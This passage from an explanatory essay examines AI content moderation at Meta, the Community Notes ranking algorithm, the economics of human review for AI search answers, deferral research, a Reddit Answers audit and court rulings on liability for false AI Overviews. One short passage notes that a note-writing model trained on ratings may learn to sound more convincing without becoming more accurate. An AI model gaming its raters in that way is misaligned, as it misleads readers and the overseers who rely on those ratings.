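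A review request is a case that would otherwise have gone to a person. Older classifiers already removed the obvious violations and ignored the obviously harmless posts, so the half that AI took over was half of the uncertain cases, a group that includes the painkiller post. Meta's target covers only certain types of content, and those may be the quickest to review. The target therefore doesn't show that Meta will dismiss nine reviewers in ten, which is what *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) concludes from the same report.

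The Financial Times also reported that Meta expected to save billions of dollars. Meta denied that cost was the reason and pointed to quality. In its tests, language models made 13% fewer mistakes than people when enforcing its rules and found 10% more real violations. Some employees told the newspaper that the rollout was too fast, that the models still removed or hid harmless posts, and that the company lacked good ways to measure the models' performance.

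Meta had been using Google's Gemini for this work and told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. It isn't clear which model produced the test results, or whether Meta repeated the tests after the switch.

Even if the numbers are right, the improvement is modest. At 91% precision, nine in every 100 removals are wrong. If people had made all those decisions with 13% fewer mistakes, almost eight in every 100 would still be wrong.

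An average can also hide groups for whom moderation got worse. Suppose 90% of cases are in English, and the model makes 20% fewer mistakes on them than people do. It makes 50% more mistakes than people on the other 10%, which are in other languages. If people are equally accurate in both groups, the model makes 13% fewer mistakes overall.

No independent test of Meta's claim appears to be public. Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) notes that there is no description of how Meta ran the tests, what it counted as an error or which languages it included.

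Meta's public statistics can't settle the matter either. Meta credited language models with reducing the share of Facebook views that go to nudity and sexual activity from 0.10–0.11% at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in mid-2026. But in March it had said that its next reports would use AI to help measure how common violations are. If the model that removes posts and the model that counts the remaining violations both miss the same ones, the statistics won't include them. Changes in measurement can shift Meta's figures. When Meta retrained its human reviewers in 2025, the measured amount of nudity on Instagram went up.

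### What employees told The Guardian

On 25 November 2026, The Guardian published accounts from several anonymous Meta employees. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes one who described "skeleton teams", with some groups having lost half or two-thirds of their staff. The same employee had tried to raise problems with particular teams and found that those teams no longer existed.

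The employees said the models often misread context, especially in languages other than English, and took down posts that broke no rule. Software also works much faster than people, so each kind of mistake reaches more users. The cuts affected both cheap contractors and full-time staff who handled complicated cases. In *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, Harrison Dupré (2026) reports that, according to one employee, even users who know someone at Meta now find it very hard to reach a person who can help.

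The trouble may be partly that moderation decisions are hard to trace. Arab48's *موظفون في "ميتا" يحذّرون من توسّع حذف المحتوى السياسي بالذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) reports that Meta's systems combine language models with older filtering and ranking software, and that thousands of constantly changing factors affect how a post is treated. Some employees suspected that political considerations shaped the systems but acknowledged this was hard to verify. Meta called claims of political enforcement baseless, repeated its 13% and 10% figures and said users could appeal.

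Outside evidence partly supports the employees. Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, recorded 657 incidents in the first half of 2026. Infobae reports that 514 of these were on Meta's platforms, compared with 210 in all of 2025. Some reports, including *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), attribute all 657 to Meta. The rise could partly reflect more people knowing where to report incidents. The group's records also don't show that each removal was wrong or that AI caused it. Meta said most of the account removals in Brazil followed court orders or election rules.

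Users said they had appealed in 296 cases, but only 98 of those cases had a documented reply, and it is unknown whether a person wrote any of the replies. In June, the Oversight Board had recommended clearer explanations for disabled accounts and human review of difficult appeals.

Meta's averages and the employees' complaints could both be accurate, because the models could make fewer mistakes overall while making more in Turkish or in posts about abortion. Employees who handle complaints see the failures and have little reason to notice the millions of routine cases that go well, and some have just watched colleagues lose their jobs. Meta chose its own tests and which results to release. It could answer much of the criticism by publishing figures on wrongful removals for each language, as judged by reviewers who hadn't seen the model's decision.

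A more accurate model also wouldn't make up for a weaker appeals process. If Meta made 13% fewer wrongful removals but reversed a third of them instead of half, more would stay in place. For every 1,000 wrongful removals under the old system, 500 would remain uncorrected, compared with 580 out of 870 under the new one.

### Community Notes

In Community Notes, users write short corrections to other people's posts and rate each other's notes, and an algorithm chooses which notes everybody sees. Twitter, now X, began testing the system in 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Meta introduced its own version in the United States in 2025, when it stopped using professional fact-checkers there. The Oversight Board later agreed to advise Meta on expanding it to other countries.

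The algorithm looks for notes that people find helpful even though they usually disagree. Its core, which X has published, predicts each rating as a sum:

rating = baseline + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The algorithm counts a rating of "helpful" as 1 and "not helpful" as 0. It calculates a viewpoint number for every rater and note based on which raters tend to agree with each other, without being given any political information. A note that pleases only one side gets a large viewpoint number, which accounts for its good ratings without adding to its helpfulness score. X's basic rule is to show a note when that score reaches about 0.4.

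Suppose 90 left-leaning and 10 right-leaning people rate a note, and the baseline plus leniency is 0.2 for all of them. Everyone on the left finds it helpful and nobody on the right does. It has 90% approval, but the algorithm gives each side's verdict equal weight and gets an average of 0.5. Subtracting 0.2 leaves a helpfulness score of 0.3, so the note stays hidden. A second note that 80% of each side finds helpful scores 0.6 and appears. (The real algorithm also shrinks its estimates when there are few ratings.)

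The notes that appear are usually accurate, at least on the one subject where doctors and scientists have checked. In a 2024 study in *JAMA*, Matthew Allen and colleagues judged 97.5% of 205 notes about Covid vaccines entirely accurate. Opposing groups can share a mistake, but their agreement seems to filter out a lot of bad notes.

X's system for user-written notes also filters out many good ones. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, a research group, found in 2025 that more than 90% of the notes written on X never appeared. Some of these were surely bad or unnecessary. But in 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had sued, looked at 283 misleading posts about US elections for which users had proposed accurate notes. Ordinary users saw no note on 209 of them. On a divisive subject, a correct note may never get enough support from people on the side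 whose claim it corrects.

Notes also tend to appear late. In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025), Isaac Slaughter and colleagues estimated that attaching a note cut later reposts by about 46%, but reposts over a post's whole life by only about 12%. The ratio of these figures suggests that roughly three-quarters of reposts happen before the note is attached.

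AI might help with both the shortage and the delay. In July 2025, X began a trial letting outside developers connect language models to draft notes on posts where users have asked for one. X labels these drafts, and people's ratings still determine whether anyone else sees them. In *Supernotes* (2024), Soham De and colleagues found that a model could combine several users' notes into one that people preferred to the best original about three-quarters of the time.

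*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025), a paper by academics and members of the Community Notes team, describes the risks of using AI to write notes. A model that learns from ratings may learn to write notes that sound fairer and more convincing but are no more accurate. A model can also produce thousands of notes in an hour, and each one needs ratings. If AI writers triple the number of drafts while volunteers do no more rating, the average draft gets a third as many ratings, and a good note may take even longer to appear.

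## Would the platforms' mixed system work for search answers?

Part of the mixed system would work. Software could withhold doubtful answers much as it removes doubtful posts. But people couldn't review the uncertain cases, because there would be far too many and the user would be gone before a reviewer reached the answer. Reviewers would do more good working on common questions and checking the software itself.

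### A post and an answer compared

| | Post on a social platform | AI search answer |
|---|---|---|
| Life and audience | May stay up for months and reach thousands of people | Usually appears once, to one user |
| What reviewers look for | A broken rule | A false claim or a missing condition |
| Who might report it | Any viewer, including people who know the subject | One user, who asked because they didn't know |
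| Who can appeal | The author | Nobody |
| What the company can change | It can remove, hide or label the post | It can also rewrite the text |

A harmful post keeps doing harm until someone removes it, so a late review is still useful. If a post would have had 40,000 views and a reviewer removes it after 10,000, the review prevents three-quarters of the harm. A harmful AI search answer usually does its harm within about a minute, so a later review can only help people who ask the same question afterward.

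Platform reviewers mostly compare posts with written rules. In the invented case of the woman offering her leftover painkillers, the reviewer needed only the photographs, the caption and the rule against selling drugs. Checking a fact means finding a source and understanding it, and platforms have given that work to different people. *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* (2020) describes reviewers who enforced the platforms' rules while fact-checkers at outside organisations looked at suspected misinformation. Most errors in search answers need a fact-checker. The exceptions are answers that would be harmful even if true, such as a description of a suicide method, and the platforms' approach should work fairly well for those.

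Platforms also get a lot of free help from their users. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) explains that Facebook created a review job whenever a user reported something or a classifier flagged it. Suppose one viewer in 1,000 recognises a false claim and reports it. A post with 10,000 viewers will almost certainly get at least one report, but an answer with one reader has only a one in 1,000 chance. The real chance is probably lower, since people tend to search for things they don't know. If 10,000 people get the same mistake in different words, the company might receive ten reports about ten different texts, and it would need software to recognise that they describe the same fault.

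When a platform wrongly removes a post, the author usually notices, and appeals help the company see where its software is too strict. If a search engine withholds a good answer, the user sees the ordinary links and has no reason to complain. To find these mistakes, the search company would have to keep some of the withheld answers and ask people to judge them. This should be easy for Google, since the audit of baby-care searches found Overviews that Google had generated and then hidden.

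Search companies have one big advantage over platforms because they can edit their own models' answers. They can cut a doubtful sentence, add a condition or have the model try again, whereas a platform shouldn't rewrite a user's post, because that would attribute to the user words they didn't write. If a checker objected only to the claim that occasional ibuprofen is fine with lisinopril, the search company could still show the warning about regular use.

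### Show it, withhold it or ask a person

A simple rule for escalation compares the expected cost of each choice. Let *p* be the estimated probability that an answer is seriously wrong. *H* is the harm if the user sees a wrong answer, and *B* is what the user loses if the company withholds a good one. *R* is the cost of asking a person, which includes the reviewer's pay, the user's wait and the delay to other cases. If reviewers make no mistakes, the expected costs are:

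- show the answer: *pH*
- withhold it: (1 − *p*)*B*
- ask a person: *R*

The company should choose whichever is smallest. Without reviewers, it should withhold an answer when *p* is above *B*/(*H* + *B*). With reviewers, a middle band of uncertain cases may be worth sending to a person. The table uses assumed values of *H* = 20 and *B* = 1, so a wrong answer does 20 times as much harm as a good answer does good.

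| Cost of asking a person (*R*) | Show if *p* is | Ask a person if *p* is | Withhold if *p* is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | below 2.5% | 2.5–50% | above 50% |
| 0.8 | below 4% | 4–20% | above 20% |
| 1 | below 4.8% | never | above 4.8% |

As reviewers get busier, *R* rises and the band shrinks, disappearing when *R* reaches *HB*/(*H* + *B*), which is always less than *B*. So reviewing an answer is never worth more than a good answer is worth to the people who would see it, however dangerous a mistake would be, because the company can always avoid the harm by withholding the answer.

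This test is hard to pass when answers are reviewed one at a time. If a check costs $2.50, a good answer has to be worth more than $2.50 to its only reader. Some answers about medicines or tax probably are, but an answer giving an actor's age isn't. An approved answer that many people will see passes easily, because *H* and *B* grow with its audience.

The rule leaves out what the company learns from a review, and that knowledge can make some extra checks worthwhile. The rule also depends on a good estimate of *p*, so the company will show any answer that the checker wrongly rates as reliable.

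### How many cases would reach a person?

A review queue keeps growing unless cases arrive more slowly than reviewers clear them:

cases per day < number of reviewers × checks per reviewer per day

For Google's 1,500 raters, at ten minutes a check, the limit is 72,000 cases a day.

Suppose that 1% of answers are seriously wrong, and that an automated checker flags 90% of these and 5% of the rest. (All three rates are invented.) For a million answers, the results would be:

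| | Seriously wrong | Not seriously wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9,000 | 49,500 | 58,500 |
| Passed | 1,000 | 940,500 | 941,500 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 15% of the flagged answers are bad, because good answers are so much more common to begin with.

If Google produces 1.88 billion answers a day, the lower of the two estimates, the checker would flag about 110 million of them, roughly 1,500 times what the raters could read. Limiting human review to dangerous subjects wouldn't solve the problem. If one answer in 1,000 is about drug interactions, the checker would flag about 110,000 answers a day on that subject alone, and 1,500 people couldn't check that many.

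Facebook has had far more reviewers relative to the number of items. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, cite company figures from 2023 of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers. That is around 2 billion posts a day, which is close to the lower estimate for Overviews, but with ten times as many reviewers. If a post takes one minute to check and an answer takes ten, Facebook's reviewers could check 100 times as many items.

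A company also needs reviewers to have some spare time. Makhijani and colleagues simulated a small group of reviewers with 1,660 hours available. When the work took 1,601 of those hours, a case took 189 seconds on average from arrival to decision. Moving another queue to the same reviewers raised the work to 1,653 hours and the average to 1,343 seconds, or more than 22 minutes. The work grew by only 3%, but the delay became seven times as long, because reviewers who are almost never free can't catch up after a busy spell. A platform can accept a 22-minute delay on most posts, but a search user would probably find even three minutes too long.

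### What automatic withholding would cost

If nobody can read the flagged answers, the company can withhold them all. In the example, users would lose 49,500 good answers per million to avoid 9,000 bad ones. Each day, Google would withhold about 93 million good answers and 17 million bad ones, and nearly 2 million bad ones would still get through.

That is 5.5 good answers for every bad one, so withholding is worthwhile only if a bad answer does more than 5.5 times as much harm as a good one does good. This is surely true of a wrong answer about a drug interaction, but probably not of one about a film's release date. Since users keep the ordinary links, *B* is only the extra benefit of having an answer alongside them.

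The company could have the model try again before withholding anything. If 15% of the 58,500 second attempts are wrong and the checker works as well as before, it would pass about 47,200 good answers and 900 bad ones, and the company would withhold the other 10,400. This would save most of the good answers, but it would nearly double the number of bad answers that reach users, from 1,000 to about 1,900 per million.

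Even that is probably optimistic, because a model that misread a page once may misread it the same way again, and a checker that wrongly flagged the first version may flag the next. If the company allows many attempts, it will also end up choosing versions whose errors its checker can't detect.

### Research on crowded review queues

Computer scientists use the term "learning to defer" for the problem of deciding when a machine should hand a case to a person. Much of the early research assigned a fixed penalty to each handover. Lykouris and Weng instead model the cases as a queue, in which each new case makes the others wait.

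In their model, software decides immediately whether to keep or remove each new post, and whether to send it for review as well. The software's decision stands until a reviewer reaches the post and corrects any mistake. The post joins the queue if

*β* × *r* × *ℓ* ≥ *Q*

Here *r* is the expected harm per hour from leaving the software's decision alone, *ℓ* is how many hours people will go on viewing the post, and *Q* is the number of similar posts already waiting. The company chooses the weight *β*, and a higher value sends more posts to reviewers. (The model works in "periods", which could be hours or minutes.)

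Suppose *β* is 0.01 and a post has an expected harm of 0.4 an hour for 5,000 hours, or about seven months. The left side is 20, so the post joins the queue if no more than 20 similar posts are waiting. Most AI answers are on screen for much less than an hour, but even if one with the same hourly harm stays up for a full hour, the left side is only 0.004, and the answer joins the queue only when nothing else is waiting.

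The rule can still be useful for search, but the queue should contain questions rather than individual answers, because thousands of people may ask the same question over the next month even if each answer lasts only a minute. Reviewers should see each question with several of the answers it produces, and the company should apply their decision to everyone who asks it later.

Lykouris and Weng also show why simpler policies fail. In one example, a post arrives every hour and the only reviewer needs two hours on average to check one, so the best arrangement reviews half the posts. If software decides everything, the total loss is twice the minimum. If every post goes to the reviewer, the queue grows until people have stopped viewing most posts by the time the reviewer reaches them, and the loss is at least a third above the minimum.

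Fixed thresholds have a related weakness. A platform that always sends reviewers every post scoring between 0.60 and 0.95 will overload them on busy days and leave them idle on quiet ones. In a simulation where the number of reviewers kept switching between nine and two, the queue-based rule stayed close to the best possible result, while policies that ignored the queue did much worse. These findings come from mathematical analysis and simulations, not a trial on a real platform, and the model assumes that reviewers are always right.

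Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, apply a similar idea to answers from language models. Their system has the model answer a question several times and treats agreement among the answers as a sign of confidence. It sends the question to an expert when

*c* × (1 − *h*) > *M*

where *c* is the cost of a wrong answer, *h* is how often answers at that level of confidence are right, and *M* is the full cost of adding one more case to the queue. If a wrong answer costs 10 and *M* is 2, the system defers whenever *h* is below 80%. If a backlog pushes *M* up to 6, it defers only below 40%.

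The system therefore shows more doubtful answers when its experts are busy, and it shows all of them when the queue is full. That would be dangerous for a search engine on the day of a shooting, when both questions and mistakes multiply. But the model doesn't include the option of withholding an answer. A search company could show only the links when reviewers fall behind, so that users would miss some good answers during a backlog rather than see more bad ones.

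The decision rule also depends only on the confidence level, not on the question, and it gives every mistake the same weight. A search engine would need a higher *c* for medicines than for films. Agreement between answers is a weak signal for some errors. If the leaflet leads the model to omit the kidney condition every time, the answers will agree perfectly despite the error.

Both papers deal with a problem that a search company could easily overlook. Only human review shows whether the system's decision was right. Suppose 20% of answers at some confidence level are wrong, but the first three reviewed happen to be correct. A system that relies on the average will treat that level as safe and stop sending those answers to experts, so it will get no further reviews to correct its estimate. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using a deliberately low estimate of accuracy until enough reviews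 have come in.

Lykouris and Weng give a more extreme example with long-lived text posts and short-lived videos. Half the texts were harmful, and so were 95% of the videos. Because the texts lasted longer, they always had the longer queue, and reviewers always took them first. In a simulation of 100,000 periods, reviewers never saw a video under one plausible algorithm, so it never learned that videos were usually harmful and left them all up. The researchers fixed this by reserving a place at the front of the queue for one case at a time from a type the software had little data on. Answers about breaking news could also go unreviewed, since each question is soon out of date.

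Saketos and colleagues tested their method on mathematics problems and medical exam questions. On 50,000 medical questions, taking account of the queue made no difference when experts always finished before the next question arrived, but a large difference when they fell behind. But exam questions have an answer key, and the experts in the model never make mistakes. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) reports that developers can train a good deferral system with far fewer expert labels than usual. This would make the system cheaper to build, but it wouldn't reduce the number of doubtful answers once it was running.

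### Answers made from moderated posts

If a search engine draws on posts that people have already moderated, its answers might get some human oversight without further review. Reddit is a good place to test this because volunteers moderate its communities, users vote comments up or down, and Reddit Answers, the site's AI search feature, builds its replies from those comments. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* put 10,000 questions to Reddit Answers three times each and compared the comments the feature used with others in the same discussions.

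Much of the moderators' oversight did not reach the search answers. Moderators can mark a comment to show that they are speaking officially. The odds that Reddit Answers used such a comment were about a hundredth of those for an otherwise similar comment in the same discussion. Many official comments are presumably routine reminders of the rules, which an answer can safely leave out. But a moderator's warning that the advice in a thread is dangerous would probably be left out too.

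Ordinary corrections seem to be at risk of being left out too. On Reddit, people usually correct a comment by replying to it. But 92% of the comments that Reddit Answers used were direct responses to the original post, compared with 53% of all comments. The comments it used also came earlier, a median of 1.2 hours after the post, compared with 5.9 hours for the rest. Someone reading the answer may therefore see a confident early comment but miss a pharmacist's reply in the thread explaining what was wrong with it.

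Votes strongly influenced which comments Reddit Answers used. The typical comment it used had a higher score than 91% of those in its thread. Only 0.53% of the comments used had a score of zero or less, compared with 5.1% of all comments. Avoiding unpopular comments probably keeps out some bad advice, but a high score shows only that people liked a comment, not that it was true. The researchers didn't check whether the answers were true, so the audit can't show whether this selection makes them more or less accurate. The researchers also couldn't see how the system ranks comments, and some of these patterns may arise because the chosen comments answered the question more directly.

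The writing stage also removes most of the first-person words that show a claim is one person's experience. Words such as "I" and "my" made up 3.3% of the words in the quoted comments but only 0.06% of the words in the answers. If somebody wrote "I take ibuprofen with lisinopril and I've been fine", the answer might say that the combination is usually fine. A moderator could reasonably leave the comment up, since it breaks no rule and may be true of the person who wrote it. But the answer makes a different, general claim that no moderator approved.

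Moderation also varies between and within communities. A typical answer drew on about seven communities, each with its own rules and moderators. Koshy and Choi (2024) note in *Venire* that moderators in the same community can disagree, but one person often decides alone because moderators are short of time. Their system uses past decisions to predict which cases moderators would disagree about and sends those to several people. They found that this helped moderators settle difficult cases more confidently. Search companies could do the same with borderline answers, instead of having two raters score and debate every case.

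Automated checkers wouldn't easily make up for what is lost. The audit used two of them to test 2,000 claims against the Reddit comments behind the answers. One flagged 28.8% of the claims as unsupported and the other flagged 11.0%. Both flagged 8.7%, and at least one flagged 31.1%. A company that sent human reviewers every claim flagged by either checker would give them more than three times as much work as one that sent only the claims flagged by both.

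In the audit, about 42% of pairs of repeated searches on questions from large communities used exactly the same sources, and nine-tenths of those pairs had nearly identical text. Of the 8,657 pairs with different sources, only one had nearly identical text. If Reddit fixed the sources for a common question, the wording would therefore stay almost fixed too, and a reviewer's approval would be much more useful. Google would need to run its own test because its systems may behave differently.

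Refusals were even more stable. Reddit Answers declined about 1% of the questions and made the same choice all three times for 99.5% of them. A company can apparently be quite consistent about when to withhold an answer, even when the answers it gives vary.

### What is left for reviewers

On high-risk topics, specialists would do more good by writing lists of essential facts than by reading flagged answers. Software could then withhold any answer that leaves out a listed fact. If each list takes an hour, ten pharmacists could cover the 10,000 drug pairs people ask about most in roughly six months. For other pairs, the company could show only links.

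Review before publication is best suited to common questions. But keeping 2 million approved answers current would take all the raters' time, so Google would need a smaller collection to leave some raters free for other work.

Complaints would provide a third source of cases. The company could rank them by likely harm and expected audience, as the platforms do. For search, the audience is the number of people who will ask the question before the answer changes. A reviewer would need to look at several versions of the answer, not just the one in the complaint.

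People also have to decide how cautious the software should be on each subject. If a wrong answer about medicines does 100 times as much harm as a good one does good, the company should withhold any answer with more than about a 1% chance of being seriously wrong. If the ratio for film trivia is two to one, it should accept a risk of up to about 33%. Data about accuracy cannot supply these ratios, because they are judgements about how much different kinds of harm matter.

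People then have to test the checker, which takes surprisingly few of them. In the worked example, about one in 940 of the answers that passed the checker was seriously wrong. If raters read 10,000 of those answers, chosen at random, they should find about 11 bad ones. Allowing for chance, that result would mean the checker catches between 83% and 95% of bad answers. Google's 1,500 raters could read that many answers in a little over an hour, and could repeat the test for 50 combinations of subject and language in about a week.

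The raters' mistakes would cause more trouble than the size of the sample. If they wrongly rejected just 1% of the good answers, they would report about 100 false errors along with the 11 real ones. The company would then conclude that its checker caught fewer than half of the bad answers, when it really caught 90%. To prevent this, specialists should recheck every answer the raters reject, which here would be only about 110.

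## Who is legally responsible for an answer that nobody reviewed?

Two German courts have held Google responsible for false AI search answers that no employee wrote or read. Both issued urgent first-instance orders after those affected had complained to Google. American courts don't appear to have gone as far, and the EU's rules on AI and online services don't require anyone to read an answer before it appears.

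### Hosting a statement or making one

A shopkeeper who writes a libel on the shop's noticeboard is legally responsible for it from the start, but if a stranger put it there, the shopkeeper usually becomes responsible only after learning of it and leaving it up.

Internet law makes a similar distinction. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) protects a company that hosts other people's content unless the company knows the content is illegal and fails to act. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act usually protects the host even after a complaint. Both protections assume that someone else made the statement. ORF Middle East points out that generative AI calls this assumption into question, because the platform's own system produces the disputed text.

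Germany's Federal Court of Justice had already ruled on two simpler search features. In 2013 it treated autocomplete suggestions as Google's own content, but held Google responsible only once the company knew of a possible violation. In 2018 it decided that a search engine has to act on a link only after someone reports an obvious violation. AI Overviews take material from other people's pages, as links do, but Google's model generates the wording and presents it as an answer.

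### The Munich publishers

In January 2026, Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam" to the name of an online bookshop. The AI Overview for that search began with "Yes" and accused the shop's owner, a Munich publishing house, of luring customers into subscriptions and demanding money they had already paid. It also named a company that belongs to the publishing house.

According to a Munich regional court judgment of 28 May 2026 (LG München I, 2026), the Overview had linked the publishers to companies they had no connection with. One of the Overview's sources was a law firm's warning that didn't mention the publishers.

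The publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it couldn't process complaints sent to that email address and referred them to an online form, which they used. A search on 10 February produced much the same text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. The answer later changed to include a warning not to confuse the publishers with a dubious company.

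Google argued that it had only displayed other people's information automatically, so it had to act only on an obvious violation, and that the complaint hadn't shown one. It also said that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly.

The court rejected these arguments. German law distinguishes between someone who causes a violation directly and someone who contributes to another person's violation, and the judges put Google in the first group. The Overview had its own wording and structure, including a section of advice for customers. Most importantly, it made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. The publishers couldn't have sued the owners of those pages over claims the owners never made, so if Google weren't liable, the publishers might have had no remedy.

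The judges also thought that Google could have compared the Overview with its sources without contacting the people who wrote them. The Federal Court had spared search engines a general duty to check links because people need search engines to use the web. The Munich judges said that people can find their way around the web without Overviews. Google said at the hearing that liability would make AI search impossible, but offered no evidence.

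Linking to the source doesn't replace checking the facts, either. For several of the damaging claims, the court required Google to show that they were true, and complaints by unknown users on review sites weren't enough. An Overview that accurately repeats a false accusation could therefore still be unlawful.

German law strongly protects opinions, and the court classed some of the disputed statements as opinions. But it gave Google's free-speech interest less weight because an algorithm had produced these statements and they didn't express anyone's conviction. The statements also rested on a false connection between the companies.

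The court banned eight statements about the publishing house and seven about a company it owns, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. It awarded no damages because the publishers had asked only for an injunction. It rejected their objections to two other statements, one of which wasn't in either Overview. Google had argued that there was no danger of repetition because the text had already changed, but the judges disagreed because the software might produce the same claims again.

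*Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported on 15 June that Google was set to appeal. No result appears to be public. Google said in a statement that Overviews are designed to "reflect" information that already exists on the web (quoted in The Decoder, *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026), but this Overview's main mistake was a connection that none of its sources had made.

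The judgment is narrower than some headlines implied. The judges said a duty to check an Overview might reasonably begin only when somebody complains, but they didn't have to settle the point because the publishers had complained twice. After a complaint, however, Google can't limit itself to obvious violations.

### The wrong professor

A court in Aachen applied the Munich reasoning to AI Mode on 24 September 2026. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes the case of a doctor who had left his professorship at a university hospital that summer. People who searched for his name and the German word for a suspension from work read that he had been suspended, convicted of a crime and involved in several employment disputes. All of this information was about a different former professor.

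The doctor wrote to Google on 28 August, the day a colleague told him about the answer. Google replied that it would take no action. A lawyer's letter on 15 September didn't help either. Nine days later, the court banned three versions of the text. Pfitzer doesn't mention an appeal.

The court stressed that Google could easily have checked the complaint. The judges wrote that if the company had put the doctor's objections to its own AI, it would have discovered that the statements were false. They apparently didn't expect a person to investigate. A second automated check might well have worked in this case, because the doctor had explained the mix-up. But a model that confuses two people once can confuse them again, so an automated check isn't a safe way to handle every complaint.

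### A different view from Berlin

Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court ruled for Google in a trademark and unfair competition dispute. The search was for "scent twins", perfumes that smell like well-known brands (LG Berlin II, 2026).

*AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), by the law firm Grünecker, explains that the Berlin judges wouldn't treat the answers as Google's own commercial communication. In their view, users understand an Overview as a summary of other websites.

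The two results are compatible, because a company can be responsible for a false accusation without having advertised every perfume that its software lists. But the courts disagree about how people read an Overview, which affects both kinds of case. The Munich judges thought that readers have little reason to check an answer that seems complete. They relied on earlier rulings about people who read only headlines, not on evidence about AI search. An experiment could test which court is right by showing people an Overview and then asking them who made its claims.

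### The American suits

In the US case closest to the Munich one, Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar contractor, sued Google in 2025 over an AI Overview that said the state's attorney general was suing Wolf River for deceptive sales practices. The attorney general had sued other solar companies, but not Wolf River. Wolf River says customers cancelled contracts because of the mistake, and it is seeking at least $110 million. No court appears to have decided yet whether Google is liable.

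Microsoft faced a lawsuit in 2023 over a mix-up much like the one in Aachen. Bing's AI answer had combined information about Jeffery Battle, who teaches about aerospace, and Jeffrey Leon Battle, who had a terrorism conviction. A judge sent the case to private arbitration, so it produced no public decision on who is responsible for an AI search answer.

OpenAI won the best-known American case, in Georgia in May 2025. ChatGPT had told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist soon realised this was false and never published it. The judge found that a reasonable reader in his position wouldn't have taken the answer as fact, partly because ChatGPT had warned about errors. Walters also hadn't shown that OpenAI was at fault or that he had suffered any harm. The result might have been different if customers had believed the claim and cancelled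 their orders, as Wolf River says its customers did.

German and American law differ greatly on fault. The Munich court could ban the false statements without finding that Google had been careless. An American plaintiff who wants damages usually has to prove at least negligence, and a public figure has to prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. That is hard when nobody at the company has seen the statement. In *Large Libel Models?* (2023), the law professor Eugene Volokh suggests that a company could become liable if it learns of a specific false statement and doesn't take reasonable steps to block it. That would bring American law fairly close to the Munich approach.

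OpenAI has argued that ChatGPT has free-speech protection under the First Amendment, according to an opinion article in Live Science. The argument is worth taking seriously because a company makes something like editorial choices when it trains a model and decides what the model may answer, and because readers have an interest in receiving those answers. If every false sentence could lead to a lawsuit, the company might withhold many true ones.

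Even human speakers don't have a general right to defame people. The First Amendment mostly affects how much fault a plaintiff has to prove, so it doesn't necessarily protect a company that leaves a false accusation up after learning the facts. It is also unclear how far the First Amendment protects machine output. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida said she wasn't prepared, at that early stage, to treat the output of Character.AI's chatbots as speech.

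The two legal protections are also hard to combine. Section 230 covers information that somebody else provided, so a company that defends an AI answer as its own expression will find it harder to argue that the information came from others.

### When nobody's reputation is at stake

Defamation law wouldn't help the reader of the invented answer about ibuprofen and lisinopril, because omitting the condition about kidneys doesn't damage anyone's reputation.

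Other businesses can sometimes challenge a wrong medical answer. PPC Land reports that plastic surgeons sued Google in Frankfurt over an Overview about penis enlargement. They lost in September 2025 because the judges found the answer "ultimately not false" when read as a whole. But the judges thought a false Overview could break competition law by unfairly diverting readers from the surgeons' websites. heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI* describes this as a way for companies to challenge false AI texts. Such lawsuits protect businesses that compete for readers, but protect patients only indirectly.

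A patient harmed by an AI search answer might try product liability law, but in 2021 the EU's highest court ruled that wrong health advice doesn't make a printed newspaper a defective product. The Austrian newspaper in that case had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and one reader had a toxic skin reaction. The EU's new product liability rules, which cover products sold from 9 December 2026, treat software, but not information, as a product. An AI search answer is information produced by software, so courts may have to decide whether the software or the information caused the harm.

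The DSA, by contrast, doesn't need an injured person to bring a case. It requires search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including Google Search, to assess systemic risks every year. These include the spread of illegal content and risks to public health and elections. The companies must take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks they find, pay for an independent audit and publish reports on the results. The European Commission can fine a company that breaks the rules up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

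A company must also assess a new feature before launch if the feature is likely to have a critical impact on these risks. Google brought AI Overviews to Germany and several other EU countries in March 2025. Their prominence on health searches suggests they meet that test, in which case Google had to assess them before then. An assessment useful for oversight would give error rates by subject and language and explain how Google measured them. But the Act sets no maximum error rate or minimum number of reviewers, and a company can respond to a risk with better software, more raters or fewer answers.

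The Commission had asked about these risks before the launch. In March 2024 it sent Google Search, Bing and six large platforms questions about generative AI, including how they dealt with false information that AI systems invent.

Under the DSA, when users challenge a platform's moderation decision, the platform can't decide the complaint by automated means alone, and qualified staff must supervise. But this rule covers online platforms such as Facebook, and the Act puts search engines in a separate category. The rule also deals with content that users have posted. The doctor in Aachen couldn't have used it to make Google give his complaint to a person.

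### Labels and editorial responsibility

The EU's AI Act comes closest to rewarding human review. Since 2 August 2026, anyone who uses AI to generate text and publishes it to inform the public on matters of public interest has had to disclose that AI generated it. This doesn't apply if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it. A publisher therefore can't avoid disclosure just by accepting responsibility for text that nobody checked.

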